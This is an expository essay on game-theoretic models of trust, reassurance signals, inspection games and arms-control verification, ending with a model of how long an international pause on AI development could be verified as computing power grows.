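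Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that if two states would fight over an indivisible territory, both would do better by drawing lots with the same chances of winning as in a war, since they would avoid the cost of fighting. But the loser can still fight after the draw. A lottery therefore turns the problem of an indivisible object into one of keeping a promise, which the loser has to do in a single step.

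### Concessions that shift the balance of power

In the models so far, each step leaves the sides as strong as they were before, but steps that involve weapons or strategic territory change their strength. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that divide a territory between them. In each round, A demands a new division, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps all the territory. The more territory A holds, the better its chance of winning a war in the next round. A cannot credibly promise to stop making demands once it is stronger.

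Fearon found that B accepts each demand rather than fight, provided that a small transfer changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. A always demands just enough to leave B as well off accepting as fighting. Suppose that A's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that d is 0.9, and that a war would cost B half of what the whole territory yields in one round. A then takes another 0.5 per cent of the territory each round. If the states start with equal shares, B has no territory left after 100 rounds.

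The process can stop earlier if territory affects military odds less. If the odds change only half as fast as in that example, A's demands level off at a 60–40 division. If they change faster, the initially weaker state loses everything or nearly everything. Fearon's states divide a fixed territory and have no mutual gain apart from avoiding war. Two rivals who disarm in step and keep their relative strength would not face the same step-by-step losses, but a side that gives up its main means of retaliation in return for money might.

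Small steps may be impossible where control of a river or mountain pass abruptly changes each side's chance of winning a war. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump in that chance can lead to war if the states are patient enough. Powell argues that this happens because the model includes the damage from war as a one-time loss, which becomes negligible relative to an endless future. If war instead destroys a fixed share of all future benefits, patient states fight only over larger jumps. If that share is 10 per cent, the chance of victory must jump by at least about 11 percentage points.

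Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when power shifts in one period by more than the states would save by not fighting. The rising state would have to compensate its rival over several periods, but it will stop once it is strong enough. Its rival expects this and attacks while it still can. With the same 10 per cent loss from war, a transfer that shifts the odds by 20 points at once would meet this condition, but two transfers of 10 points would not. Dividing the transfer can therefore prevent a war, but the weakened side ends up just as weak.

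A weapons programme may not shift power at all if a rival can see it in time. The Political Violence at a Glance blog post *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by Debs and Monteiro, who argue that a stronger state able to observe such a programme fully could strike before it delivered weapons. The weaker state knows this, so it doesn't start one. On their account, such shifts in power lead to war only when states are uncertain about them.

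### Starting small with an unknown rival

Small steps can also help a side find out its rival's type. Suppose two trustworthy sides each think there is only a 20 per cent chance that the other is trustworthy. That is below the threshold of 1/2 that applies when both sides choose at the same time, so neither would risk the whole agreement. They could instead divide it into a test step and a remainder, and go on to the remainder only if both held back in the test.

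With d at 0.9, a trustworthy side will take part in the test only if it covers no more than 37.5 per cent of the agreement, because a larger test puts too much at risk with a rival that is probably an exploiter. If the test covers less than about 35 per cent, an exploiter does better by behaving well in the test and cheating on the larger remainder, so good behaviour doesn't show that a side is trustworthy. A test between those two sizes shows whether each side is trustworthy, and two trustworthy sides can then complete the agreement.

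Adding this one test step lowers the trust threshold from 1/2 to 1/6. Below that, no single test is both small enough for a trustworthy side to accept and large enough to expose every exploiter. The economist Joel Watson studied longer series of steps in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). In his models, the stakes begin low and rise, and exploiters reveal themselves as the relationship grows. Watson found that trustworthy partners can build up to full cooperation however pessimistic they are at first, as long as they start small enough.

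The steps in his model grow, while those between two known exploiters have to shrink. Trustworthy sides can leave a large step until the end because, once they are sure of each other, neither gains by cheating on it. Two exploiters can't, because both would be tempted to cheat on a large last step. But shrinking steps expose a trustworthy side most at the start, when it knows least about its rival.

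## Models of a first move that proves good intentions

Besides starting an exchange, a first move can be evidence of good intentions if an exploiter would not have made it. The rival can then risk more at the next step. *Reassurance* means acting to raise the other side's estimate that one is trustworthy.

### Osgood's unilateral steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known plan for reassurance, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side declares that it means to reduce tension, then takes a series of modest steps without negotiating them first. It announces each step in advance, presents it as part of the wider policy and invites the other side to reply in some form. It then carries out the step on schedule and in a way the other side can check, even if the other side has promised nothing.

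Other rules limit the risk. No step may endanger the initiating side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons or to meet a conventional attack. The steps are spread across different regions and kinds of activity so that together they don't seriously weaken the initiating side in any one area. The steps get larger only if the other side reciprocates, but the initiating side keeps taking small ones for a considerable time even if it gets no reply or tension rises elsewhere. Osgood compared the process to courtship rather than marriage, and hoped it might give negotiations the momentum they lacked.

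His reasoning was psychological. In a tense rivalry, each side sees its own weapons as defensive and the other's as proof of aggression. Either side can dismiss a single concession as a trick, or as a sign that pressure is working. A long series of steps, each carried out as announced, is harder to dismiss. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, President Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and his 1963 initiative towards the Soviet Union started from the view that mistrust was distorting how each side saw the other.

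This explains why a suspicious rival might come to believe a trustworthy side, but not why an exploiter couldn't follow the same rules. An exploiter loses little by taking a small, reversible step, and may gain a great deal if the rival lowers its guard in return.

### Kydd's two rounds

The political scientist Andrew Kydd looked for steps that an exploiter would refuse to take. His central result, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000), is that trustworthy sides can reassure each other if they are more willing than exploiters to take risks for mutual restraint.

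His model has two rounds. In each, both sides choose at the same time whether to hold back or advance. Each side knows its own type but not the other's, and sees the other's first-round choice before making its second. Let s be the share of the total stakes at risk in the first round, and let p again be the probability that the rival is trustworthy. With the payoffs used so far, two trustworthy sides would risk everything in a single round only if p were at least 1/2.

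Suppose trustworthy sides hold back in the first round and exploiters advance. The first round then reveals each side's type. If both held back, they hold back again in the second round, and otherwise both advance. This is an equilibrium only if neither type would do better by acting like the other.

An exploiter that holds back in the first round gets 3 instead of 4, or 0 instead of 1, for each unit at stake. It therefore loses s, the amount at stake in that round, whatever its rival does. In return, a trustworthy rival will trust it in the second round, where it can advance and get 4 instead of 1. Since the rival is trustworthy with probability p and the second round has 1 − s at stake, the expected gain is 3p(1 − s). The exploiter will not imitate a trustworthy player if s is at least 3p(1 − s), or equivalently, at least 3p / (1 + 3p).

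A trustworthy side that holds back gains 1 per unit if the rival also holds back, because it gets 3 instead of 2, and loses 1 per unit if the rival advances. Its expected first-round loss is s(1 − 2p). If the rival is trustworthy, the second round brings 3 per unit instead of 1, so the expected gain is 2p(1 − s). This gain is at least as large as the loss if s is at most 2p.

When p is 1/3, the first round must therefore carry between 1/2 and 2/3 of the stakes. The table shows what happens inside and outside that range. The gains are calculated on the assumption that the rival takes restraint as proof of trustworthiness.

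| Share at stake in round one | Exploiter's cost and gain from restraint | Trustworthy side's cost and gain from restraint | Who would hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.07 and 0.53 | Both types, so restraint proves nothing |
| 60% | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.20 and 0.27 | Only trustworthy sides |
| 80% | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.27 and 0.13 | Neither type |

Within the range, a trustworthy side does best with the smallest share that still deters imitation, because it could lose that share to an exploiter. With a share of 1/2, it can expect a total of 1.33, compared with 1 if both sides advance throughout.

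The range of permitted sizes narrows as p falls, and at p = 1/6 only one size is left, 1/3 of the stakes. The test step in the last section had the same limit, because discounting later payoffs changed the permitted sizes but not the lowest workable level of trust.

*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* describes other patterns outside the range. If trust is already high and little is at stake in the first round, both types hold back at first and the exploiters cheat in the second round. If trust is low and the first round is small, some exploiters imitate trustworthy sides, and trustworthy sides respond to restraint only some of the time. At every level of trust, the model also has an equilibrium in which both sides advance in both rounds. Kydd set it aside because sides that trust each other enough would have little reason to settle on it.

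### When the safe step is too small

Gradualism favours small first steps because they limit the loss if the rival cheats. But a step that is easy for a trustworthy side may also be easy for an exploiter. If p is 1/3 and the first step covers 10 per cent of the stakes, an exploiter gives up 0.1 by behaving well and can expect 0.9 later. Practising on minor issues, as Schelling advises, may help two sides learn how to deal with each other, but good conduct on those issues is weak evidence of what either will do when more is at stake.

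Offensive realists think that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions. They argue that signaling faces a "Goldilocks problem", in which a frightened state will find any convincing signal too dangerous, and any signal it finds safe will risk too little to convince. Kydd replied that trustworthy states and exploiters lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only exploiters also give up a chance to exploit when they send the signal. In his 2005 book he concluded that trustworthy states can find suitable signals however little they trust each other at first.

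That conclusion depends on what an exploiter gains by winning trust. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* sets the value of a successful deception to an exploiter at 2 and the value of mutual restraint to a trustworthy side at 2, both measured against mutual advance. With those payoffs, a suitable first round exists for any p above zero. In the payoffs used here, deception is worth 3 and mutual restraint 2, so at low trust the exploiter is more willing than the trustworthy side to take the risk.

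Even where a suitable size for the first step always exists, it may be hard to achieve. With the payoffs from *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* and p at 5 per cent, the first round would have to account for between 9.1 and 10 per cent of the stakes. Governments don't measure the value of an arms agreement that precisely. The rival must also recognise how much the other side gives up by taking a step, and may not even notice the removal of a few missiles among routine changes to a large force.

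Small steps can still help if they come after the signal. Suppose p is 0.1. If everything else is left to a single second round, the first step must carry at least 23 per cent of the stakes to deter imitation, but a trustworthy side would accept no more than 20 per cent. If the two sides instead divide the rest into ten equal steps and stop if either cheats, an exploiter that has won its rival's trust does best to behave well for nine steps and cheat on the tenth. This earns it only 2.1 per unit of the remainder instead of 3, so a first step of 17.4 per cent is enough to deter imitation. The lowest workable level of trust falls from 1/6 to 1/42.

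The two approaches can therefore be combined by following a fairly large opening step with a series of small ones. The opening step separates sincere rivals from insincere ones, and the small steps limit how much an insincere rival who still gets through can take by cheating. This works only if each side can see every later step in time to stop.

### What an open first move reveals

The result of Kydd's model depends on the two sides choosing simultaneously. Suppose instead that one side moves first in plain view, and the rival can respond before either has gained anything. If the first side advances, the rival will advance too, and the first side gets R. If the first side holds back, it gets C or S. Either way, it never gets T, the only payoff in the table that differs between the two types.

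An exploiter then loses exactly as much from restraint as a trustworthy side does, and has more to gain later if the rival believes it. No opening step of this kind, whatever its size, can show which type made it. The rival's response is more revealing, because a trustworthy rival gains 1 per unit by answering restraint with restraint, while an exploiter loses 1.

An open first move thus works mainly as a test of the other side. The rival learns something about the side that makes it only if that side could have advanced without an early answer and chose not to. This information matters a great deal if the sides must later act at the same time or in secret, because each must then rely on what it believes about the other. If the same side leads at every later step, it matters little, since the rival can always respond to what it sees.

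Osgood's rule of continuing even without a reply has a similar problem. Against a rival that keeps advancing, a side that holds back gets 0 instead of 1, whichever type it is. An exploiter that expects to win trust eventually could accept that loss as easily as any other type. Persistence may still make a side seem less hostile, as Osgood expected, but with these payoffs it doesn't show which type the side is.

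To prove good intentions, a first move must hurt an exploiter more than a trustworthy side even when the rival offers nothing in return. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* lists several candidates from earlier research, including cutting military spending, passing up an easy opportunity to expand and building mainly defensive weapons. A state that plans to attack loses more by shifting money from tanks to fortifications than a state that only fears attack.

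### Domestic choices as signals

Political scientists have recently extended the two-round model to domestic policies. When a government frees prisoners or reforms its economy, much of what it gains and loses does not depend on what a foreign rival does. If trustworthy governments tend to like the policy and exploiters tend to dislike it, adopting it can signal good intentions without exposing the government to much danger.

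Suppose that 60 per cent of the payoff from the first step depends only on a government's own choice, and the other 40 per cent depends on both sides' choices, as before. Before weighting, the first part is worth 3 to either type of government if it reforms. If it doesn't, that part is worth 2 to a trustworthy government and 4 to an exploiter. Even if the rival is certain to take advantage, a trustworthy government gets 1.8 in total from reforming and 1.6 from refusing. An exploiter gets 1.8 from reforming and 2.8 from refusing. With the rival certain to take advantage, a trustworthy government would break even if 50 per cent of the payoff depended only on its own choice.

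Above that point, the upper limit on the size of the first step disappears, because a trustworthy government would reform even without hoping to impress anybody. Domestic reform can therefore begin with a dramatic change, whereas arms control would have to begin with a carefully measured one. The lower limit remains, and with p at 0.1 the reform must carry at least 23 per cent of the stakes to deter exploiters.

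Preferences at home and abroad do not match perfectly, so the signal is weaker in practice than in this example. If 80 per cent of trustworthy governments and 30 per cent of exploiters would adopt a reform, seeing the reform raises p from 0.10 to about 0.23. That is too low for a full agreement in one round, but it is above 1/6, so the two sides could take a suitable first step in arms control involving between 41 and 46 per cent of the stakes.

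The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev is the leading example. In 1986 he released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that Sakharov's release had affected some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. The Soviet leaders expected greater openness to reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient, and neither benefit depended much on what the United States did.

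The case supports but doesn't prove the idea that domestic reform can start the process. Gorbachev was also making concessions on arms in those years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In his 2005 book, Kydd gives the most weight to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which he treats as the first important costly signal. Much of the evidence that the reforms had an earlier effect comes from officials' later recollections.

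Illiberal policies can also reassure. After Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in 1961, American officials worried about his past Communist ties and waited before supporting him. His government cracked down on Communists and pressed ahead with economic reforms, and by the end of the year President Kennedy had received him at the White House. Park risked little by acting while the United States was still withholding its cooperation, because he wanted these policies anyway. But South Korea was a client seeking American support, so the case is weaker evidence about two rivals who might attack each other.

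### Why a moderate hawk may be believed

The effect of a signal also depends on who sends it. Kenneth Schultz argued in *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005) that moderate hawks are better placed than doves to make peace with a rival. Such leaders distrust the rival more than most but still prefer mutual restraint to exploiting the rival.

How much a rival can learn from an offer about whether a country will keep to an agreement depends on the reputation of the leader who makes it. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the country would support lasting restraint. A committed dove might make an offer in 90 per cent of cases where the country would support restraint and 80 per cent of cases where it wouldn't. The offer then raises the rival's estimate only from 50 to 53 per cent. If a moderate hawk would make an offer in 60 per cent of cases where the country would support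 restraint and 10 per cent where it wouldn't, the estimate rises to 86 per cent. An extreme hawk's offer might be even more informative, but a leader who wants to exploit the rival, or sees no chance that the rival is trustworthy, will hardly ever make a sincere one.

Domestic politics also affects how long an agreement lasts. A hawk's opponents are likely to be doves who support the deal and would keep it if they won office, while a dove's opponents may promise to cancel it. Hawks can also gain votes by showing that they aren't reckless, whereas doves often need to show that they aren't weak. Reagan's public standing on Soviet policy improved when he took a more moderate line.

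This gives hawks an advantage once they decide to make an offer, but it doesn't make them more likely to make one. A country that waits for a hawk may wait a long time, and a dove who fears looking weak may pass up a first move that both countries would have welcomed.

### Paying to join an institution

A side can also show its intentions by accepting burdens to join an institution. Martin (2017) notes in *International institutions* that institutions can usually punish members only mildly for breaking their commitments. They can partly make up for this by imposing burdens on a state before it joins. A state that intends to stay and cooperate may accept these burdens, while one that intends to cheat may not.

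The payoffs used here show how an entry cost and a fine for breaches work together. Suppose that the existing members hold back, that an institution can fine a member 0.4 for a breach, and that a breach then ends cooperation. An exploiter would gain 1 by cheating, so the fine alone is too small to stop it. An exploiter that cares little about the future, with d at 0.2, would join, cheat at once and end up 2.6 better off than if it had stayed outside. A trustworthy state with d at 0.9 gains 2 in every round of membership, which is worth 20 in all. Any entry cost between 2.6 and 20 therefore keeps out the exploiter and admits the trustworthy state.

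If the institution raised its fine to 0.45, the minimum effective entry cost would fall to 2.55. With a fine above 0.5, even this exploiter would do better to keep the agreement, so the institution would not need to screen it out. With the original fine but a larger temptation to cheat (T at 6 instead of 4), the entry cost would have to be at least 4.6. This matches one of Martin's hypotheses, that existing members should demand more from an applicant that could gain a lot by reneging later. They should also demand more from one that expects large benefits from future cooperation.

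The example works because the exploiter is impatient. If the two states met only once, membership would be worth 2 to the trustworthy state and 2.6 to the exploiter, so any entry requirement burdensome enough to keep out the exploiter would keep out the trustworthy state too. A patient exploiter may keep the agreement for the sake of later rounds, and then there would be no need to screen it out.

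Martin found her hypotheses consistent with existing research on peacekeeping and on the World Trade Organization, which asks applicants for reforms and concessions before they join. This only modestly supports the signalling explanation, because members might demand a lot simply because an applicant badly wants to join. Applicants who expect to gain most would then concede most even if nobody doubted their intentions.

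### Rivals who change or pretend

A signal shows what a side wanted when it sent it, and as Jervis warned, leaders cannot bind their successors. If a trustworthy government has a 10 per cent chance each year of turning into an exploiter and never turns back, a rival given perfect proof today will be less than 50 per cent confident after seven years. That is less trust than the rival needs to cooperate when both sides choose once and at the same time.

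One reply is to send new signals from time to time, which is easier in a long exchange than in a single bargain. Another is to choose a first move that changes later payoffs as well as present beliefs. If a state dismantles the factory it would need for a breakout, a later government may gain so little from advancing alone that T falls below C. Even an ambitious successor would then prefer to hold back if it expected the rival to do the same.

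An exploiter may also be willing to sacrifice more in the first round than its rival thinks. In the example with p at 1/3, suppose that an exploiter could win a decisive victory in the second round, raising its T there from 4 to 8. Imitation is then worthwhile unless the first round carries at least 70 per cent of the stakes, but a trustworthy side will accept no more than 67 per cent. Neither side can observe the other's T directly, so a rival may mistake a deceptive sacrifice for proof of good intentions. Dividing the second round into smaller steps helps here too, provided that no single step offers a decisive victory.

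A signal can still be useful when some exploiters imitate it. If a quarter of exploiters imitate and every trustworthy side holds back, seeing restraint raises p from 1/3 to 2/3, above the threshold of 1/2. If more than half of exploiters imitate, p stays below the threshold. A state that always assumed the worst would ignore this information and would sometimes race against a rival it had good reason to trust.

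The two objections call for different kinds of first move. A reversible step, like those Osgood wanted, lets a side recover if its rival turns out to be pretending, but a later government can reverse it just as easily. Destroying a weapon or a factory binds that later government more firmly, but leaves the side more exposed if it has misjudged its rival.

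## Models of agreements that can be checked only in part

Ending an exchange as soon as the other side cheats works only if the cheating is discovered in time. Inspectors usually visit only some sites on some days, miss some violations and report some that never happened. An agreement can still hold despite many such gaps and errors, but inspection also has drawbacks, and in some cases no amount of checking will satisfy both sides.

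### How much detection deters cheating

In game theory, an *inspection game* is a contest between an inspector and a party that may want to break the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) traces the first serious attempts to model such games to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspections. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler were among the game theorists who worked for the agency. Maschler extended a model by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector must spread a few visits over many periods while the other party keeps count of the visits.

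In the simplest model, a state compares what it gains from an unnoticed violation with what it loses if the inspector finds out. Suppose an exploiter has the payoffs used so far and its rival is holding back. The exploiter gets 3 if it complies, 4 if it cheats unnoticed, and 1 if the rival learns of the violation in time and stops holding back too. If the probability of timely detection is q, cheating is worth 4 − 3q on average, so the exploiter complies when q is at least 1/3. In general, this threshold is (T − C) / (T − R). The result fits the definition in *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), which says inspections deter a state when it expects to gain less from violating the rules than from obeying them.

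Detection can therefore deter violations even when it is far from certain. Harsher consequences reduce the necessary chance of detection further. If sanctions lowered a detected violator's payoff from 1 to −2, a one-in-six chance of detection would be enough.

Detection has to be timely because a violator caught too late still gains 4. The *response window* is the time between the start of a breakout and the point at which responding no longer helps. Avenhaus describes a model that deals only with when a violation is found. Suppose a thorough inspection at the end of each year finds any violation, and a violator gains 1 for every month until it is discovered, then receives a fixed penalty. With no other inspections, the penalty has to be 12 to deter violations. One extra inspection halfway through the year, if it never misses anything, lowers this to 6.

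If the extra inspection misses half of all violations, the best time for it is after four months, and the penalty must be worth 8. A violation that starts on the first day then lasts eight months on average, and one that starts just after the inspection always lasts eight months. Keeping the date secret helps the inspector. If the state can't tell whether the extra inspection has already happened, as might be the case with surveillance from space, a perfect inspection at a suitably random date lowers the required penalty from 6 to about 4.4.

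### False alarms and missed violations

A more sensitive inspection catches more violations but also raises more false alarms, which harm both sides. If a state were certain to comply, the inspector would do better not to inspect and so avoid false alarms, but without inspections the state would cheat. Avenhaus shows that some cheating therefore remains in equilibrium. For example, suppose that inspections catch half of all violations and raise a false alarm one time in ten, and that the inspector gains ten times as much from catching a violation instead of missing it as it loses from a false alarm. The state then cheats about 2 per cent of the time.

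The inspector can remove this remaining cheating by committing in advance to inspect at a particular sensitivity, provided the state believes the commitment. A treaty could provide this commitment by fixing inspections in advance, as long as the inspecting side can't quietly drop them after years of finding nothing.

Rivals without a court must also decide how to respond to an alarm. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) list imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation, deliberate misrepresentation and problems of control among the uncertainties that complicate attempts to slow an arms race. An accurate alarm may therefore not mean that a government chose to cheat.

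The repeated exchange between two exploiters shows how errors affect a threat to retaliate. Suppose any alarm ends restraint for good. Let α be the probability of a false alarm in a round in which both sides comply, and β the probability that a violation goes unnoticed. Complying is worthwhile if d, the weight on the next round, is at least 1 / (3 − 3α − 2β).

| False alarms per round | Violations missed | Lowest d at which both comply |
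|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.33 |
| 10% | None | 0.37 |
| None | 80% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.91 |

When d is 0.9, the agreement can withstand either kind of error alone but not both together. Missed violations make retaliation less likely, and false alarms reduce how much a violator loses from it, because an agreement that will probably end by accident is worth less.

Retaliating for ever is also wasteful. With d at 0.9, false alarms in 10 per cent of rounds and half of all violations missed, each side expects a total gain of 10.5 over mutual advance, compared with 20 if there were no false alarms. If both sides instead advance for two rounds after an alarm and then return to restraint, the gain rises to 17.1 and neither side would benefit from cheating. One round of retaliation would be too short to deter cheating. Retaliation has to last longer when monitoring is worse, and five rounds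 are needed when it misses 70 per cent of violations.

These figures assume that both sides see the same alarms and know how long retaliation will last. The results are worse when each side privately misreads the other. Suppose each side copies what it believes the other did last, and one of them once mistakes restraint for an advance. It advances in the next round, the other advances in the round after that, and they keep taking turns, so each averages 2 per round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore restraint or leave both advancing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that imperfect observation can lead to conflict spirals, traps and cycles in a repeated model where each side also learns gradually about the other's type.

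### Inspections that help an attacker

Governments could avoid many of these errors by giving inspectors more access. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they seldom do. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, a rival would notice cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other. Yet states mostly arm without agreed limits, and in 2016 they spent about 2.2 per cent of world output on their armed forces.

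Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also show how to attack it. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and its rival can respond by attacking or by arming too. Instead, the two can agree that the first state will not arm and, in return, will get better terms in their dispute. For such an agreement to work, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned.

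The payoffs used here illustrate the conflict. The exploiter complies only if the chance of detection is at least 33 per cent. Its rival gets 3 from keeping the agreement. Suppose the rival would get 1 from openly abandoning it without having learned anything, and that every 10 percentage points of detection require access that adds 0.4 to this payoff. The rival then keeps the agreement as long as the chance of detection is no higher than 50 per cent, so any level between 33 and 50 per cent works. If the same access adds 0.8 instead, the rival breaks the agreement once the chance of detection exceeds 25 per cent, and no level works.

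To find the upper limit on openness, Coe and Vaynman add what the rival could get by attacking with its new knowledge to what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. If the sum is more than the whole value of peace, no division of that value can keep both sides in the agreement. An agreement that needs inspectors is possible only if the lowest level of openness that deters cheating is no higher than the highest level that is safe. When a rival can see enough with its own satellites and spies, the sides do not need inspectors and avoid the problem.

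Cheating by itself therefore never rules out an agreement in their model. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, some level of imperfect monitoring would always be enough, even against a state that could arm quickly and whose rival could respond only slowly. If cheating were detected immediately, the cheater would arm and its rival would respond at the same speeds as without an agreement. Neither would be worse off for having tried the agreement, and both would save the cost of an arms race if they complied. This assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that inspections cost almost nothing.

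Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that, in their model, a state without an agreement refuses inspectors even though everyone knows it is arming. It refuses because admitting them would give a rival an advantage in war. A government's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of forbidden weapons than it may seem.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their most detailed case. The United States could not monitor Iraq well enough from outside. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. In 2002 American intelligence agencies still concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was pursuing weapons of mass destruction.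 The case doesn't cleanly separate fear of spying from bad intentions, because Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of exposing their weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany remained inferior. The great powers did limit large warships, which each could count through ordinary espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers likewise made most of their agreements about weapons that each could monitor by itself. They accepted inspections only in the rare cases where both thought the security risk was mild, as in the second round of negotiations on intermediate-range missiles.

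The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how important the settings were, but not how much of the spending better inspection would have prevented. Governments that reject an agreement for other reasons may also use the danger of spying as an excuse, so the danger can appear greater in negotiating records than it was.

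### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Whether the two requirements conflict depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning it into weapons. Producing the material is slow and happens in a few large plants. Making the weapons is faster and takes less space, and a state could do it at many military bases and disguise it as testing of ordinary explosives. To check the second ban, inspectors would therefore need access to far more secrets.

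Political scientists have since applied this reasoning to 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with in the modern era. They classify each technology by how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart. Inspection is more dangerous for the inspected state when a technology is widely used, because inspectors also see other weapons and commercial secrets.

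| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Agreements are easiest, as with long-range missiles since the 1970s | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors' access, as with warships and aircraft |
| Military use hard to recognise | States accept intrusive inspections of a narrow activity, as with nuclear technology | States have reached almost no agreements, as with drones and cyber weapons |

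Military long-range rockets became easier to tell apart from space rockets between 1964 and the early 1970s. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

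Coe and Vaynman attribute this change to better monitoring from outside. The later researchers cite a 1971 estimate in which American intelligence attributed the improvement to differences between the rockets themselves. Both changes reduced the need for inspectors at about the same time, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. The classification is also limited because only two cases fall in the easiest category, and the same researchers judged both the nature of each technology and the obstacles that negotiators faced.

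### When the response window shrinks

So far, the forbidden activity has been no easier at the end of an agreement than at the start. With AI it might become much easier, because chips keep accumulating during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both stop making AI systems more capable but continue safety research. One leads the other by six months. If the follower secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months rather than six to reach the leader's frozen position, because ideas spreading from the leader initially account for 81 per cent of the follower's progress, and this help fades as the gap closes.

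In Gan's model, the leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. The main example sets the restart time at zero.

Gan calculates the four payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the technology another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A joint pause gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, so C is 2.5. The same method gives T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6. Both countries are exploiters because T exceeds C.

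Inspections produce findings at an average rate of m per month if a country cheats. Over a response window of w months, the chance that they find nothing is e^(−mw). A country that breaks out gets T if nobody finds out within the window. Otherwise its rival restarts and it gets R. The rival's threat to restart is credible because R is above S. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when

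e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R, or equivalently m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.

With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is 0.383. A 12-month window requires a rate of 0.032 findings per month, at which inspectors take about 31 months on average to discover a continuing violation. Halving the window doubles the required rate.

Each country must also be willing to accept the monitoring. A joint pause is worth C − R, or 1.5, more to it than a race, and monitoring at a rate of m reduces that gain by 27m. It will therefore accept a rate of at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings per month. Dividing 0.383 by this maximum gives 6.89 months, the shortest window for which a country will accept enough monitoring.

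Meanwhile the window shrinks, because a follower that starts cheating later begins from the same position but with more chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles research capacity every year.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff from the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
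| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would leave each country with less than the payoff of 1.0 it gets from racing, so they would refuse to pay for it. The leader's capability lead is still the same as when the pause began, so the visible gap is a poor guide to how long the agreement can last.

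### Deterring a breakout and stopping one

At the minimum monitoring rate, inspectors would have only about a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breakout in time. This is the threshold from the simple inspection game, (T − C) / (T − R), with Gan's payoffs. At this probability, a calculating government is indifferent between cheating and complying. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would succeed about 68 per cent of the time.

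To hold a breakout's chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, monitoring would have to produce 0.19 findings per month. That is six times the minimum rate and more than three times the highest rate either country would accept. At the highest rate they would accept, a breakout would still have about a 51 per cent chance of success.

Deterrence at such low detection rates also requires a good estimate of how tempting a breakout is. If T were 4.0 instead of 3.2, with everything else unchanged, the critical window would be about 12.5 months, and the agreement couldn't begin. A country that assumed 3.2 when its rival's T was really 4.0 would arrange too little monitoring and might not discover the mistake until the rival broke out.

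### How much the date can move

How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and the agreement can last until month 31.8 of a planned 36. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a secret programme could catch up. At double the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, which they don't have even on the first day. Slow responses also shorten the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, the date moves to month 10.9. The last workable date is also month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six.

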